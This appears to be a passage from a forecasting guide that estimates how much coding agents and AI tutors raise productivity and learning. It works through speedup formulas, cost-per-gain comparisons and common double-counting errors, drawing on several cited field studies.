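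The starting assumption for *p* is 0.4. Coding and debugging took 20% of the week in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, while writing code, debugging and running tests took 53% in the smaller study. An agent can help with most of these tasks and some documentation, but it doesn't attend meetings or decide with customers what to build.

The assumed value of *s* is 2.5, which includes the time developers spend giving instructions and correcting the result. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated speedups between 1.5 and 13 for seven METR staff. An AI judge estimated how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts would have taken without AI. A value near the bottom of the range is sensible because METR considers these figures an upper bound and people choose to give an agent the tasks it does well.

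| Case | *p* | *s* | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Central | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| High | 0.6 | 4 | 1.82 |

Even if the vendor's figure of five were right for every task the agent touches, the overall speedup would be 1.47 with *p* at 0.4.

The forecaster should compare this result with those at other firms. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites field studies that found anything from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests, and some in which large early gains faded after a few months. The main estimate by He and colleagues was 46% more pull requests, at a company with unusually favourable conditions. Demirer and colleagues found that agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, and that all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%.

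These results support a central forecast of 1.3, or 30% more finished work per developer, with an 80% interval of 1.0 to 1.8. The lower end allows for agents helping little with the firm's older code, where He and colleagues found no significant gain. The upper end allows for better agents arriving during the year. Pull requests will probably rise by more than finished work, so the firm shouldn't treat a 50% increase in them as evidence that the forecast was too low.

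By April 2026, developers at the company studied by He and colleagues were each using an average of $856 of one coding tool a month. If a developer costs the firm $15,000 a month, that spending pays for itself only if output rises by about 6%. The central forecast is well above this, but the firm would lose money if the result fell near the bottom of the interval.

The firm won't need to wait a year to update its forecast. In He and colleagues' study, much of the gain in pull requests came early. The average gain was 32% three months after a developer adopted AI, 27% after six months and 41% after nine. If the firm first gives the agent to half its teams, chosen by lottery, and those teams are merging no more pull requests than the others after three months, the central forecast should fall to about 1.1.

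A growing queue of unreviewed code would be another reason to lower the forecast, because the extra code wouldn't be reaching customers. If agents begin to handle testing and most review reliably, *p* might rise to 0.7 and *s* to 4, which would give a speedup of 2.1. Whether developers feel faster should have little effect on the forecast.

### Common errors

A forecaster can start from 0.16 SD, Kraft and colleagues' direct estimate for large American tutoring programmes, and then ask whether the new programme is likely to do better or worse than those. This is simpler than multiplying the 0.29 SD average for human tutoring by 0.16 ÷ 0.42, the ratio of their estimate for large programmes to their estimate for all trials. That calculation gives 0.11 SD, but it corrects for the type of test twice, because the 0.29 already leaves out narrow tests.

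A forecast can also count low use twice. The 0.08 SD from the second year of the Khanmigo trial is an effect of assignment, so it already includes students who didn't use the tutor. Multiplying it by the share of students who did would adjust for low use a second time.

A small effect can be worth buying if it costs little enough. A gain of 0.035 SD is hard to see in a classroom, but a Khanmigo licence costs about $15. Saga's human tutoring raised participants' scores by an average of 0.29 SD across its two trials and cost at least $3,500 per student, or about $12,000 per standard deviation. At that rate, a gain of 0.035 SD would cost about $420. The state could therefore spend hundreds of dollars per student on supervision and still get as much total learning for its money as from human tutoring. But a state may still prefer a large gain for the students furthest behind to a tiny one for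 everybody.

**Applying a tutoring discount to full automation.** A forecaster using the Remote Labor Index score of 41% should ask how the firm's jobs differ from those in the index and how much it costs to find the failures. Dividing the score by three, as a forecaster might divide an effect on a narrow test, would give a meaningless 14%, because the judges were already looking at finished work.

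One forecasting mistake is to ignore new models. In October 2025, a firm could have correctly concluded that giving whole freelance projects to AI would waste time. By November 2026, on the same assumptions about checking, that conclusion would have been wrong. A forecast about automation should therefore state which model it assumes and when it will be revised. At the current pace, revising it every few months is sensible. The opposite mistake is to raise the forecast whenever a benchmark score goes up. Hua's results suggest waiting for evidence that the new model takes over another step of the work or needs less checking.
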